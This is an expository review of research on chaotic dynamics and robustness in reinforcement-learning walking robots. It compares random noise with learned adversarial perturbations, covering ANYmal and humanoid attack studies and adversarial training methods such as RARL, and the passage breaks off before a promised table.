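Young and Pugeault started a SAC walker several times with torso angles that differed by no more than a thousandth of a degree. The runs diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards also varied significantly. When they varied the size of a single initial perturbation, the total reward rose and fell sharply between neighbouring sizes, and some runs scored far below the usual level. Random tests would find these low-scoring runs only by chance, but anyone with a copy of the simulation could search for them.

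### What the reward leaves free

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) attribute part of the instability to the reward. The reward for Humanoid Walk, a task with a simulated human figure, constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso. Two runs in which the arms and legs move quite differently can earn the same score, so training does not favor policies that bring them back together. The simple tasks reward the policy for holding the system at a fixed place, which constrains every dimension.

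A policy is incrementally stable if a small disturbance causes only a small departure from the undisturbed run, at every later time. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy is incrementally stable exactly when its expected return varies smoothly with the starting state for every reward in a sufficiently varied family. A reward that measures the state along one direction can establish something like stability only along that direction. A smooth return on the walking reward is therefore weak evidence that the arms are stable.

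But an incomplete reward allows chaos and does not by itself produce it, and the choice of algorithm also matters. Dreamer's cart-pole policies were mildly chaotic even though the reward constrained the whole state. On Walker Stand, SAC's exponent in the 2026 experiments was 0.0433, while that of another algorithm, PPO, was 0.0084 with the same reward function.

### Penalising divergence during training

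In 2024 Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing how Dreamer is trained. Dreamer's predictive model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. They made three 15-step predictions and added the variance between them to the training loss, so the policy had to earn reward while keeping its predicted futures close together.

This penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but it stayed positive on all but one. On Walker Stand the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, while on Walker Walk it fell only from 0.161 to 0.141. Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation on six tasks. The penalised policies scored higher than ordinary Dreamer on four of them and about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run.

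The gains in reward under noise did not match the reductions in the exponent. Among the six tasks tested with noise, Walker Stand had the largest reduction but no clear gain in reward. On Cartpole Swingup the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, yet the policy did better under noise. One possible reason is that the exponent describes how vanishingly small errors grow, whereas the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1, ten thousand times the perturbation used to measure the exponent. The penalty may also have made the policies less sensitive to false readings in ways that the exponent does not capture. Young and Pugeault argued that the penalised policies would resist attacks too, but they tested only random noise.

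### GIFT: training a policy to return to its best run

GIFT, short for Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning, deals with the incomplete reward directly. Young and Pugeault first train a policy on the ordinary task. They run it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each and keep the sequence of observations from the highest-scoring run as a reference. They then continue training with a new reward,

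$$\hat r = \frac{1}{1+(\kappa D)^2}.$$

To compute $D$, the program finds the point in the reference run closest to the robot's current observation and takes the next point in that run as the target. $D$ is the distance between that target and the robot's next observation. With $\kappa$ set to about 2.4, the reward falls to one half when $D$ is 0.42. $D$ takes in every observed dimension, including the arm and leg positions that the original reward ignored. The original reward is no longer used.

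The table gives exponents and total rewards before and after this extra training. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Task | SAC exponent | SAC reward | PPO exponent | PPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 → 0.0047 | 976 → 974 | 0.0455 → 0.0526 | 961 → 904 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 → 0.0106 | 759 → 735 | 0.1068 → 0.0635 | 656 → 635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 → 0.0057 | 937 → 962 | 0.0116 → 0.0036 | 84 → 13 |
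| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 → 0.0034 | 920 → 940 | 0.0117 → 0.0048 | 28 → 4 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 → 0.0040 | 282 → 346 | 0.0096 → 0.0064 | 12 → 8 |

For SAC, fine-tuning reduced the exponent on Humanoid Walk by a factor of 56, to 0.0034, with no loss of reward. This is close to the best that a walking robot can achieve. Even a robot with a perfectly regular gait would have an exponent of about zero, because if a nudge puts it half a stride ahead, it stays half a stride ahead. In an example run, the humanoid fell under the original policy but stayed upright under the fine-tuned one from the same starting position.

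Young and Pugeault report that the exponent fell roughly tenfold for both algorithms, but their PPO results do not support that. The PPO exponent rose slightly on Walker Walk, within the margin of error, and fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 on the other tasks. PPO's humanoids had also hardly learned their tasks, scoring at most 84 points before fine-tuning and at most 13 afterwards. Their low exponents are no evidence of a stable gait, because a humanoid that has collapsed and stays down would also have a low exponent.

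Even where the method works, the policy may not return to the reference run if it starts in a state unlike those used to produce that run, and it cannot stabilise what it does not observe. The experiments did not include sensor noise or attacks.

### From one ten-thousandth to one

The number of steps that an error needs to grow from $10^{-4}$ to 1 is

$$T = \frac{\ln(10^4)}{\lambda_1} = \frac{9.21}{\lambda_1},$$

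provided that the exponent is a rate per step. Neither of the two papers states the unit, but the torso example settles it. At Dreamer's rate for Walker Walk, 0.161 per step, a difference of a thousandth of a degree grows to about three degrees in 50 steps, which fits the separation that Young and Pugeault observed at that point. A step in this task lasts a fortieth of a second. If the rate were per second, the difference would have grown by only 22% in the same time.

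On Humanoid Walk, a difference of $10^{-4}$ therefore takes 48 steps, or 1.2 seconds, to grow to 1 under the original SAC policy. Under the fine-tuned policy it would take about 2,700 steps, longer than the 1,000-step run. Better sensors would help the original policy very little, since making the error ten times smaller adds only 12 steps. Even a difference of $10^{-16}$, about the size of a computer's rounding error, would take only 192 steps to grow to 1.

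The same arithmetic explains why the return becomes jagged. Two runs collect nearly the same rewards until step $T$ and may collect quite different ones afterwards. With a discount factor $\gamma$, rewards after step $T$ make up a share $\gamma^T$ of the total weight. For a starting difference $\delta$, this share is

$$\gamma^{T} = \delta^{\,-\ln\gamma/\lambda_1}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, it is 62% for the original policy and nearly zero for the fine-tuned one. The return can have infinitely fine jumps once $\lambda_1$ exceeds $-\ln\gamma$, about 0.01 here, because differences in reward then grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Wang and colleagues proved that this threshold separates smooth training objectives from fractal ones. GIFT brought SAC's exponent below the threshold on every task except Walker Run, where it is just above at 0.0106.

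### Chaotic gaits that keep scoring

Two runs can diverge and both still score well. On Walker Stand, Dreamer had the highest exponent of any task in the 2024 table, 0.169, and scored 973 out of 1,000. The cart-pole that Dreamer controlled never settled into one position but kept moving within a region of high reward, and its states diverged while the rewards converged.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) explains how this is possible. In many chaotic systems, no one can predict where a single run will be after a few multiples of $1/\lambda_1$, yet runs from almost every starting point spend the same proportion of their time in each part of the region. If falls lie outside that region, the robot walks safely even though its motion is unpredictable. This argument applies only to the loop as it normally runs,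 because an attacker who alters every reading changes the loop and may drive the robot out of the region.

Average scores are weak evidence that falls lie outside it. Young and Pugeault report interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the runs, so a policy that fell in one run out of ten could still have an excellent score.

The exponent is itself an average, and this limits what it can guarantee. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, calculate growth over a fixed number of steps $N$ separately for each starting state. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest rate anywhere in a convex region, two runs that start there at a distance $\delta$ end no further apart than

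$$\delta\, e^{\sigma_{\max}N}.$$

This bound holds for every initial difference, whether chance or an attacker produced it, but it depends on the worst state in the region. Two policies with the same average exponent can have very different worst states. Nasir and Zenati also found that divergence can be useful. A good policy steers neighbouring runs away from an obstacle to either side, so a high rate of divergence at the obstacle's edge can be a sign of safety. Lowering the exponent everywhere would also remove this protective divergence.

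### Random noise and attacks on the same policies

If chaos were the main reason that attacks succeed, random errors should do almost as much damage as chosen ones. An attacker who makes one small change gains most by placing it in the direction where errors grow fastest. In the walker's 18-dimensional state, a random change of the same size typically has about a quarter of its length in that direction. At a growth rate of 0.161 per step, it makes up the difference in about nine steps. Producing a particular result is much harder. At the original SAC rate on Humanoid Walk, causing a fall 200 steps later with one nudge would require knowing the robot's state to about 17 decimal places. An attacker who can keep measuring the state and interfering does not need such precision.

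Experiments that apply both kinds of error show a much larger gap. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate expert policies produced by reinforcement learning. They altered the observations at every step, either at random or with a second network trained to change the policy's actions as much as possible within the same size limit. They also trained imitators with a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

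| Task | Plain: no noise | Plain: random | Plain: attack | Limited: random | Limited: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 | 2,087 | 889 | 2,647 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 4,368 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 | 5,244 | 2,348 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 | 480 | 195 | 474 | 301 |

On Walker2D, random errors reduced the plain policy's reward by 0.2%, while the attack, which was the same size, reduced it by 68%. Wu and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so we don't know whether this policy was chaotic. If it was, like the TD3 walkers of 2024, the random errors must have made the runs diverge almost immediately while barely changing the reward.

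A local approximation suggests what that was. Let $\Delta_t$ be a small departure from the undisturbed run, $A$ the way the body carries it forward, $B$ the effect of an action, $K$ the policy's sensitivity to its observations and $e_t$ the false part of the reading. Then

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (A+BK)\,\Delta_t + BK\,e_t.$$

The factor $A+BK$, multiplied over many steps, determines the Lyapunov exponent, and $BK$ determines how strongly each false reading affects the motion. These factors correspond to recovery and disturbance strength in the linear loop, and here too an attacker can choose errors $e_t$ that add up instead of cancelling. Limiting the Lipschitz constant reduces $K$ and so the effect of each false reading, but a robot that would topple without feedback needs $K$ to be large enough to keep it upright. Wu and colleagues found that too strict a limit lowers the score when there is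 no noise.

On Hopper, the limit improved the score under random noise by 27% and under attack by 23%, as we would expect if noise and attacks exposed the same weakness. On the other tasks, random noise had done so little harm that the limit had almost no room to improve the score under noise. Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst loss, but it is too loose to explain these results. For CartPole, with a Lipschitz limit of 10, a budget of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows a loss at least a hundred times the largest possible return.

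The damage an attack does depends on its method as well as its budget. A second method, which picked errors to minimise an estimate of future reward, left the plain Walker2D policy with 4,377 points. A tester using only that method would have missed the weakness.

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) provides similar evidence for errors in the actions. It compares policies on three simulated legged robots. On Hopper, policies trained only on stored data matched those that had practised on the task, both without disturbance and under random changes to the actions, but did slightly worse under optimised changes. A ranking based only on the random test would not have shown this difference.

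The timing of an attack could help show whether growing errors are responsible for the harm. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images of four policies from the Dreamer family on 20 tasks, including the three walker tasks, and found that early or frequent alterations were especially harmful. Exponential growth would make early errors more harmful, but so would two simpler effects. A robot that falls early loses more of its reward, and the policies' memory of past images can stay corrupted after the attack stops.

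### Other ways to make a gait predictable

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) rewards regular movement. A second network predicts each action from the previous action and the states before and after it, and the policy loses reward when the prediction is poor. On five simulated locomotion tasks, records of the resulting movements compressed further than those of SAC, which indicates more repetitive motion. When the robot's mass was halved, the policies kept 75.5% of their normal reward across these tasks and a sixth, compared with 69.7% for SAC. Under the strongest observation noise the gap was smaller, 78.8% against 77.7%. The experiments did not include attacks.

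*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) reports that a real humanoid robot, TOCABI, vibrated visibly in all three walking tests under an unrestricted policy. Limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant stopped the vibration, but the robot followed its speed commands less accurately. Each test lasted five seconds and included no attack, so these results support the method only for everyday disturbances.

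In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) used simple oscillators to move the joints in a fixed rhythm, without sensor feedback. The oscillators performed respectably in five simulated locomotion tasks and lost less performance than learned policies when sensors were noisy or failed. This result follows partly from the design, since false readings cannot affect a controller that uses none. However, such a controller also cannot correct its rhythm after a push.

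## The ANYmal four-legged robot: passing random tests and failing a searched attack

Simulated walkers lose far more reward to chosen errors than to random errors of the same size, but a simulation only approximates how a real foot meets the ground. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison on a real robot, ANYmal, a four-legged machine of about 50 kilograms from ETH Zurich. They attacked two learned policies, a deliberately simple one and one that had already walked through difficult underground terrain in a robotics competition.

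### Four random tests and a learned adversary

The simple policy walks without a camera or a map of the terrain. At each step it receives 48 numbers: the command, the direction of gravity, the motion of the body, the positions and speeds of the twelve joints, and the policy's own previous output. In simulation, Shi and colleagues commanded it to walk forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. They pushed the robot's body horizontally, with at most 100 newtons along the direction of travel and 100 newtons to one side. Each limit is about a fifth of the robot's weight.

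| Source of the push | How the force changes | Reacts to the robot? | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random constant force | Stays the same throughout | No | None |
| Random force | Changes every 2 seconds | No | None |
| Full force in a random direction | Changes every 2 seconds | No | None |
| Random impact | Lasts 0.2 seconds | No | None |
| Learned adversary | Can change at every control step | Yes | Every run |

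The robot did not fall in any of the 1,000 random trials, but this is evidence only about pushes drawn in the same way. The adversary is a second neural network that receives the same 48 numbers as the walking policy and outputs a force. It learned by trial and error against the finished policy.

Part of the adversary's advantage is timing. A random force that changes every two seconds leaves the robot time to recover, whereas the adversary can push again during the recovery. Unlike the random tests, the adversary also uses the joint readings, which show how the legs are placed, and its network has already been trained toward pushes that this particular policy handles badly.

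The adversary had all these advantages at once, so the result does not show which mattered most. Another experiment reduced the difference by using the same entry point and force limit for random and adversarial pushes. Shi and colleagues trained a similar policy, with terrain readings added, under random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A new adversary still made the robot fall, but the policy withstood stronger attacks than one trained without random pushes. Further training against the adversary let it withstand stronger attacks still. This is close to a clean test of whether training on random pushes protects against chosen ones, and it shows that the protection is partial.

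Fixed tests are still common, and some are called "adversarial". *SafeMind* (2026) describes a four-legged robot's controller that survived all 200 runs in each of four "rare-event and adversarial" scenarios: a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of friction, a 300-millisecond loss of perception and a 10-centimetre drop. These conditions are severe but set in advance, so they are more like the four random tests than like an adversary that adapts to the policy.

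### One hundred people with joysticks

Shi and colleagues also tested whether people could find the simple policy's weakness by hand. They recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, taught them the simulator's controls and gave each of them five minutes. The volunteers could use joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons on each axis and to overwrite its sideways and turning commands, within limits of 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second respectively.

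Three of the human attackers made the robot fall, and it stayed up against them for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A learned adversary made it fall in 1.38 seconds and more violently, with the body rolling at 5.04 radians per second, compared with 2.80 for the most violent human attack.

To make the contest fairer, the researchers withheld the joint readings from this adversary and let it act only five times a second. It still succeeded, which shows that an attacker does not need detailed knowledge of the legs or very fast reactions. The comparison still favours the adversary because it had trained against the policy at length in simulation, and a volunteer with a week to practise might have done much better.

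Practice helps an adversary because there are so many possible attacks to search. As a rough count, if each of the four inputs (two forces and two commands) takes only its highest or lowest value, seven updates in 1.4 seconds allow $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, different sequences. Nobody knows what share of them topples the robot. A learning adversary can use each near-fall to improve its next attempt, rather than sampling the sequences blindly as a random test does.

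The contest is weak evidence of how hard a real attack would be, because a serious attacker would also use an optimiser if they had a copy of the policy and a simulator to run it in.

### Why an attack on the reward left the robot standing

Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the walking policy's reward, a zero-sum design that many adversarial training methods use, including RARL. The adversary never learned to make the robot fall.

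The cause is how the reward adds up. A walking policy earns points for following its speed command and loses them for faults such as high torques and poor foot clearance. A fall ends the run, and the reward is zero from then on. Suppose clumsy walking scores −0.2 points per step. If an adversary keeps the robot walking clumsily for 1,000 steps, the total is −200, but if it topples the robot after 100 steps, the total stays at −20. A zero-sum adversary, which tries to make the robot's total as low as possible, therefore does better by keeping the robot on its feet.

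The adversary that worked maximises a different sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\big)\Big].$$

The adversary loses a point for every step that the robot survives, and the attack failed without this penalty. The auxiliary reward $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ grows when the body tilts, when it shakes and when a joint exceeds its torque limit. These signals guide the adversary before it has caused its first fall. Training took 240 iterations with the full reward, 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term.

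An attack may therefore fail because its objective was badly chosen, as the reward-minimising attack on Wu and colleagues' simulated walker also suggested. Changing the objective can also reveal other kinds of damage. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the objective, they found attacks that made the robot's body hit its own front leg or overloaded a knee motor.

Their objective has one more term that limits how sharply the adversary's output can change. Without it, the adversary jumped between the largest positive and negative values. Those attacks also worked in simulation, but real sensor errors rarely jump like that.

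### The policy from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The second policy was much harder to make fail. Team CERBERUS used it when it won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American defence agency's competition for robots that explore tunnels, caves and other underground spaces. The policy receives 341 numbers per step, including 208 measurements of terrain height, and has a memory of earlier steps. It rarely failed in the field.

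Shi and colleagues set the adversary's budgets from experience with robots in the field:

| Entry point | Limit | Largest change per 0.02-second step |
|---|---|---|
| Speed commands | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s; 0.05 rad/s |
| Orientation readings | 3° of error on each axis | 0.3° |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

An input therefore takes at least a fifth of a second to grow from zero to its limit. The foot forces, which represent stumbles and slips, are about 3% of the robot's weight.

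The adversary failed when it could use only one of the three entry points, but succeeded with any two or all three. Combinations are bound to have some advantage, because an adversary with two entry points can always leave one unused. Each failure also shows only that one search found no successful attack. Even so, the results suggest that a manufacturer who tests false readings, odd commands and pushes one at a time could pass a robot that fails when two of them occur together.

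Natural failures can also have several causes at once. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six causes of falls in hardware experiments with a humanoid robot: sensor noise, outside forces, slipping, tripping, delays, and differences between the robot and its model. These causes rarely occurred alone. A sensor might drift while something pushed the robot, or a foot might slip during a control delay. To train a fall detector, Meng and colleagues therefore simulated one to three causes at a time, in proportions based on how often they had seen the causes occur together.

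The ANYmal experiments did not compare attacks at different points in the stride, although a survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), interprets them as proof that an attacker can systematically exploit weak moments in it. The experiments do show an adversary using its surroundings. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge before making it fall there, while on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first.

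### Two degrees, three degrees and the robot's own errors

For the test on the real robot, Shi and colleagues attacked only the commands and the orientation readings, because they could not reproduce the simulated foot forces accurately. Walking on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, it stayed up in both. To protect the hardware, they stopped the real robot before it hit the ground.

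Three degrees is within the robot's ordinary range of error. ANYmal estimates its orientation from motion sensors and leg positions because it cannot measure it directly. On flat indoor ground, the estimate differed from motion-capture measurements by almost 3 degrees at worst. The errors are larger on slippery or uneven ground.

Later estimators have not removed the problem. *Attention-Based Neural-Augmented Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2026) compares four methods on a legged robot in conditions where its feet often slipped. On one type of terrain, their average rotation errors ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 degrees over five metres of travel. These errors are similar in size to ANYmal's peak error, though not directly comparable because they built up over a distance.

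Each false orientation could have come from the estimator, so a monitor that rejects implausibly large readings would either miss the attack or also reject some normal readings. An operator could have given each command. Only the sequence was unusual. The adversary kept matching the errors to the commands and to the robot's motion until the robot lost its balance, which natural errors would do only by coincidence.

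Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they did not estimate how often ordinary errors and commands would combine in this way. The policy's record in the field suggests that this happens rarely. It could still be much more likely than with independent noise, because an estimator's error tends to persist for many steps.

Even without an attacker, the pattern of sensor errors can strongly affect how well a learned controller performs. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's dance policy, trained with independent sensor noise, relied too much on its position estimate. On the real robot, the estimate drifted and the policy kept adjusting to a false position. It completed the routine only on a foam mat with someone steadying the robot by hand. A version trained with errors that drift and persist danced unsupported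 on a hard floor for 22 seconds before it failed. This version had scored lower in simulation, 35.4 points against 40.3, so a standard noise test ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The comparison covers only one robot and one routine.

The ANYmal attack assumes a strong adversary, one who can read all of the policy's inputs and overwrite both its commands and its orientation estimate. An intruder with that much access could probably do damage by simpler means, such as cutting power to the motors, so this attack would appeal mainly to someone who wanted the fall to look like an accident. The result is useful to safety engineers even if no such attacker exists, because it identifies a failure that can occur with every input in its normal range.

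### What a few falls on hardware can support

Shi and colleagues do not report how many times they ran the attack on the real robot. One run is enough to show that the robot can lose its balance under errors of up to 3 degrees, provided that nothing else caused the fall, but other claims may need more runs. The simulation predicted the fall before the hardware test, which makes another cause less likely. A weakness that existed only in the simulator's physics would probably not have appeared on the real robot.

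A handful of runs is much weaker evidence of how reliably the attack works. If the robot had fallen in three runs out of three, the true probability of a fall could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The boundary between 2 and 3 degrees is also uncertain. If each attack toppled the robot half of the time, one run of each would produce the reported pattern in a quarter of cases. Agreement with the simulation makes such a coincidence less likely.

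Another reason not to treat 2 degrees as a safe limit is that the weaker attack was a scaled-down copy of the 3-degree attack. An adversary trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

Hardware falls are expensive, so the choice of trials matters. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose new ones, aiming for varied failures. In 30 trials of a four-legged robot, the first ten chosen at random, it found more varied failures than purely random selection did. Trials chosen this way are good for finding weaknesses, but they don't represent normal use, so the share that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

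### Fine-tuning against the attack

Shi and colleagues then used the adversary to improve the competition policy. They continued training it in simulation, with a 5% probability that the robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this probability low because a robot that falls constantly during training tends to learn overcautious movement.

New adversaries, trained against the fine-tuned policy, could no longer make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The policy also withstood these attacks on the real robot while an operator applied extra pushes. It reacted more effectively than the original policy on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. It also coped with rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain paths.

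Ordinary walking hardly changed. Across four types of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by −0.006 to +0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76.

The better footing on slippery surfaces suggests that training against an adversary also helps with natural disturbances. This may be partly because the adversary's foot forces imitated slips, but the extra training could also have helped by itself. Giving a second policy the same amount of extra training, but with only random disturbances, would have shown how much of the gain came from the adversary.

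The simple policy's results are a reason for caution in interpreting the failed new attacks. Its first adversary could push the robot only to one side. After fine-tuning had strengthened the policy against those pushes, a second adversary, which could push both ways, toppled the robot mainly by pushing it the other way. In a related experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of a policy's original training. The robot needed two rounds of attack and fine-tuning, one for each side, to resist pushes from both. Each round fixed the weakness that its adversary had found, and a new search could attack only through the entry points that the researchers allowed. None of these attacks altered the 208 terrain measurements, for example.

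Similar attacks also work on controllers that are not learned. Shi and colleagues kept the same limits on commands and orientation errors and made another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, fall in simulation. Its model predictive controller plans movements by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem with a physical model, so an overreacting neural network cannot be the whole cause. Legged balance may be vulnerable to well-timed errors under many kinds of feedback, although one attack on a different robot does not show whether learned policies are more or less vulnerable than other controllers. Nobody measured Lyapunov exponents for these controllers, which might have shown how much the growth of small errors contributed.

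### Two-legged robots trained against attacks

*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall. The adversary altered the speed commands and the apparent direction of gravity, and it pushed the robot's feet. After training the walking policy normally, the researchers alternated five times between improving the adversary and improving the policy.

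They then tested the policy on random disturbances. Under the strongest random noise in its commands, it completed 73 of 100 simulated runs, while a policy without adversarial training completed 12. In ten-second tests with constant pushes of up to 30 newtons in various directions, adversarial training raised the average time before a fall from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds. Both policies completed a real indoor course of about 100 metres, the adversarially trained one in 3.1 minutes and the other in about six. The gain was large for random noise, which entered through the same commands that the adversary had altered, and smaller for steady pushes on the body, which the adversary had not used. Maslennikov and colleagues did not attack the finished policy again, so their results cover only natural disturbances.

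Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Keep on Going*, tested both kinds of disturbance on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary can alter sensor readings, actions, motor settings and the terrain map, each by a small amount. Joint angles can be wrong by about 0.9 degrees, for instance, and torques by 5%. At every step it also decides whether to attack at all, by setting a switch $b_t$ to 1 or 0. It maximises

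$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big] - \lambda\sum_t b_t,$$

where $\hat R_t$ rewards falls and unstable movement, and $\lambda$ is a price for each step of attack. The price makes the adversary save its attacks for vulnerable moments. In one simulated run, it struck as the robot moved from flat ground onto stairs.

Domain randomisation and the adversary used the same entry points and limits. The table gives the share of simulated runs that the robot survived.

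| Training | Random disturbances | Searched attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The second and third policies look nearly equal in the random test, where they differ by three percentage points, but they differ by almost 96 under attack. Domain randomisation improved survival under random disturbances by 17 points and made no difference under attack. This is compatible with the ANYmal result, where random pushes in training gave some protection, because the two experiments measured different things. Shi and colleagues lowered the force until the robot survived, which reveals partial protection. Zhang and colleagues tested at one fixed budget, where a policy can still fail every time even if training has made it somewhat harder to defeat.

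The 95.7% is more convincing if the adversary had a chance to adapt to the finished policy, because a policy can learn to resist one adversary's attacks and still be vulnerable to another's.

The adversarially trained policy also did better on real ground. In 50 trials on each of five surfaces, it crossed each one in 84% to 95% of trials. On sand it succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 73% for the domain-randomised policy. In a smaller experiment with 20 trials per surface, the gap was widest on stairs, where the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 85% of trials and the domain-randomised policy in 45%. In a separate test, a humanoid trained with domain randomisation lost its balance 65 seconds into a two-minute dance, while its adversarially trained counterpart finished.

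Selective attacks were important to this result. When Zhang and colleagues let the adversary attack at every step, the policy became too cautious and lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than the domain-randomised one. A very high penalty per attack also made training less effective, because the adversary then attacked too rarely for the policy to learn anything from the attacks. Shi and colleagues had avoided overcaution by limiting the share of robots under attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited the steps at which the adversary attacked.

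### Random torques that react to the robot

Ordinary random pushes neither react to the robot nor aim to harm it, while an adversary does both. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained policies with disturbances that react to the robot's state but have no aim. At the start of each simulated run, a program fills a small neural network with random weights $\phi$. During the run, this network turns the robot's state $s$ into additional joint torques:

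$$\tau_\phi(s) = \sigma_{\lim}\tanh\big(\mathrm{MLP}_\phi(s)\big).$$

The limit $\sigma_{\lim}$ is 50 newton-metres for the joints, and similar random forces of up to 80 newtons act on the body. The network is never trained, so its torques are not chosen to do harm. Because they depend on the state, they can imitate effects such as a joint that stiffens as it bends, which randomising a fixed list of physical constants cannot reproduce. Half of the simulated robots trained without these torques. Cha and colleagues consider this necessary for learning a proper gait.

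The researchers tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. In simulation, under the conditions used to train the domain-randomised policy, the method's policy survived 99.7% of 2,048 runs and the domain-randomised policy survived 94.1%. When the researchers widened the ranges of those conditions by 10% and also varied the ground friction, survival fell to 98.4% and 89.5% respectively. With springs added to every joint, which neither policy had been trained with, the method's policy walked at 0.36 metres per second instead of the commanded 0.8, and the domain-randomised policy did not advance.

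On the real TOCABI, both kinds of policy followed commands about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat six centimetres thick, every trained version of the domain-randomised policy fell, while every version trained with reactive torques stayed up.

A designer can therefore greatly improve robustness to natural disturbances without training an adversary. The experiments included no searched attack, so they do not show whether reactive random torques also protect against an adversary. The G1 results show that a high score under random disturbances is not enough to establish such protection.

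## Training against an adversary: whether the protection carries over to natural disturbances

Legged robots that trained against an adversary also did better on sand, stairs and slippery floors. But researchers can compare only a few policies on real hardware, and the ANYmal policy had extra training as well as an adversary. Simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart are small enough that researchers can train dozens of policies that differ mainly in the disturbances they faced during training.

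### Two players with opposite rewards

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the best-known method, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They based it on $H_\infty$ control, and later researchers use it mostly as a baseline. They reasoned that an error in a simulation acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as though something were pushing its feet backwards. If its torso is a kilogram heavier than simulated, it moves as though a force of about 10 newtons were pulling the torso down and another force were resisting every acceleration. A policy that can withstand any force up to some limit should therefore also withstand modelling errors equivalent to forces within that limit.

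RARL treats training as a game. At each step, both players observe the state $s_t$. The policy $\mu$ chooses a motor command $a^1_t$, the adversary $\nu$ chooses a force $a^2_t$, and the simulator computes what happens next. The policy receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so the training seeks

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

Nobody can solve this game exactly for a walking robot, so RARL trains the two players in turn. It freezes the adversary and improves the policy over several rounds of simulated runs, then freezes the policy and improves the adversary in the same way, and repeats the cycle. If the adversary stayed frozen throughout, the policy could learn to resist only that adversary's particular forces.

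In RARL, the researchers choose where the adversary's forces act and set a limit on their strength. In the 2017 experiments, the adversary pushed the centre of the pendulum, the foot of a one-legged hopper, or both feet of a two-legged walker. RARL is the same as ordinary training if the force limit is zero, but if the limit is very high, no policy can do the task and there is no success to reward.

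Some of the adversary's forces resembled natural conditions. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity and reduced friction, much as a slippery floor would. It also learned to exploit motion. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath.

### What the 2017 experiments compared

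Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm without an adversary. The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each group when nothing disturbed it.

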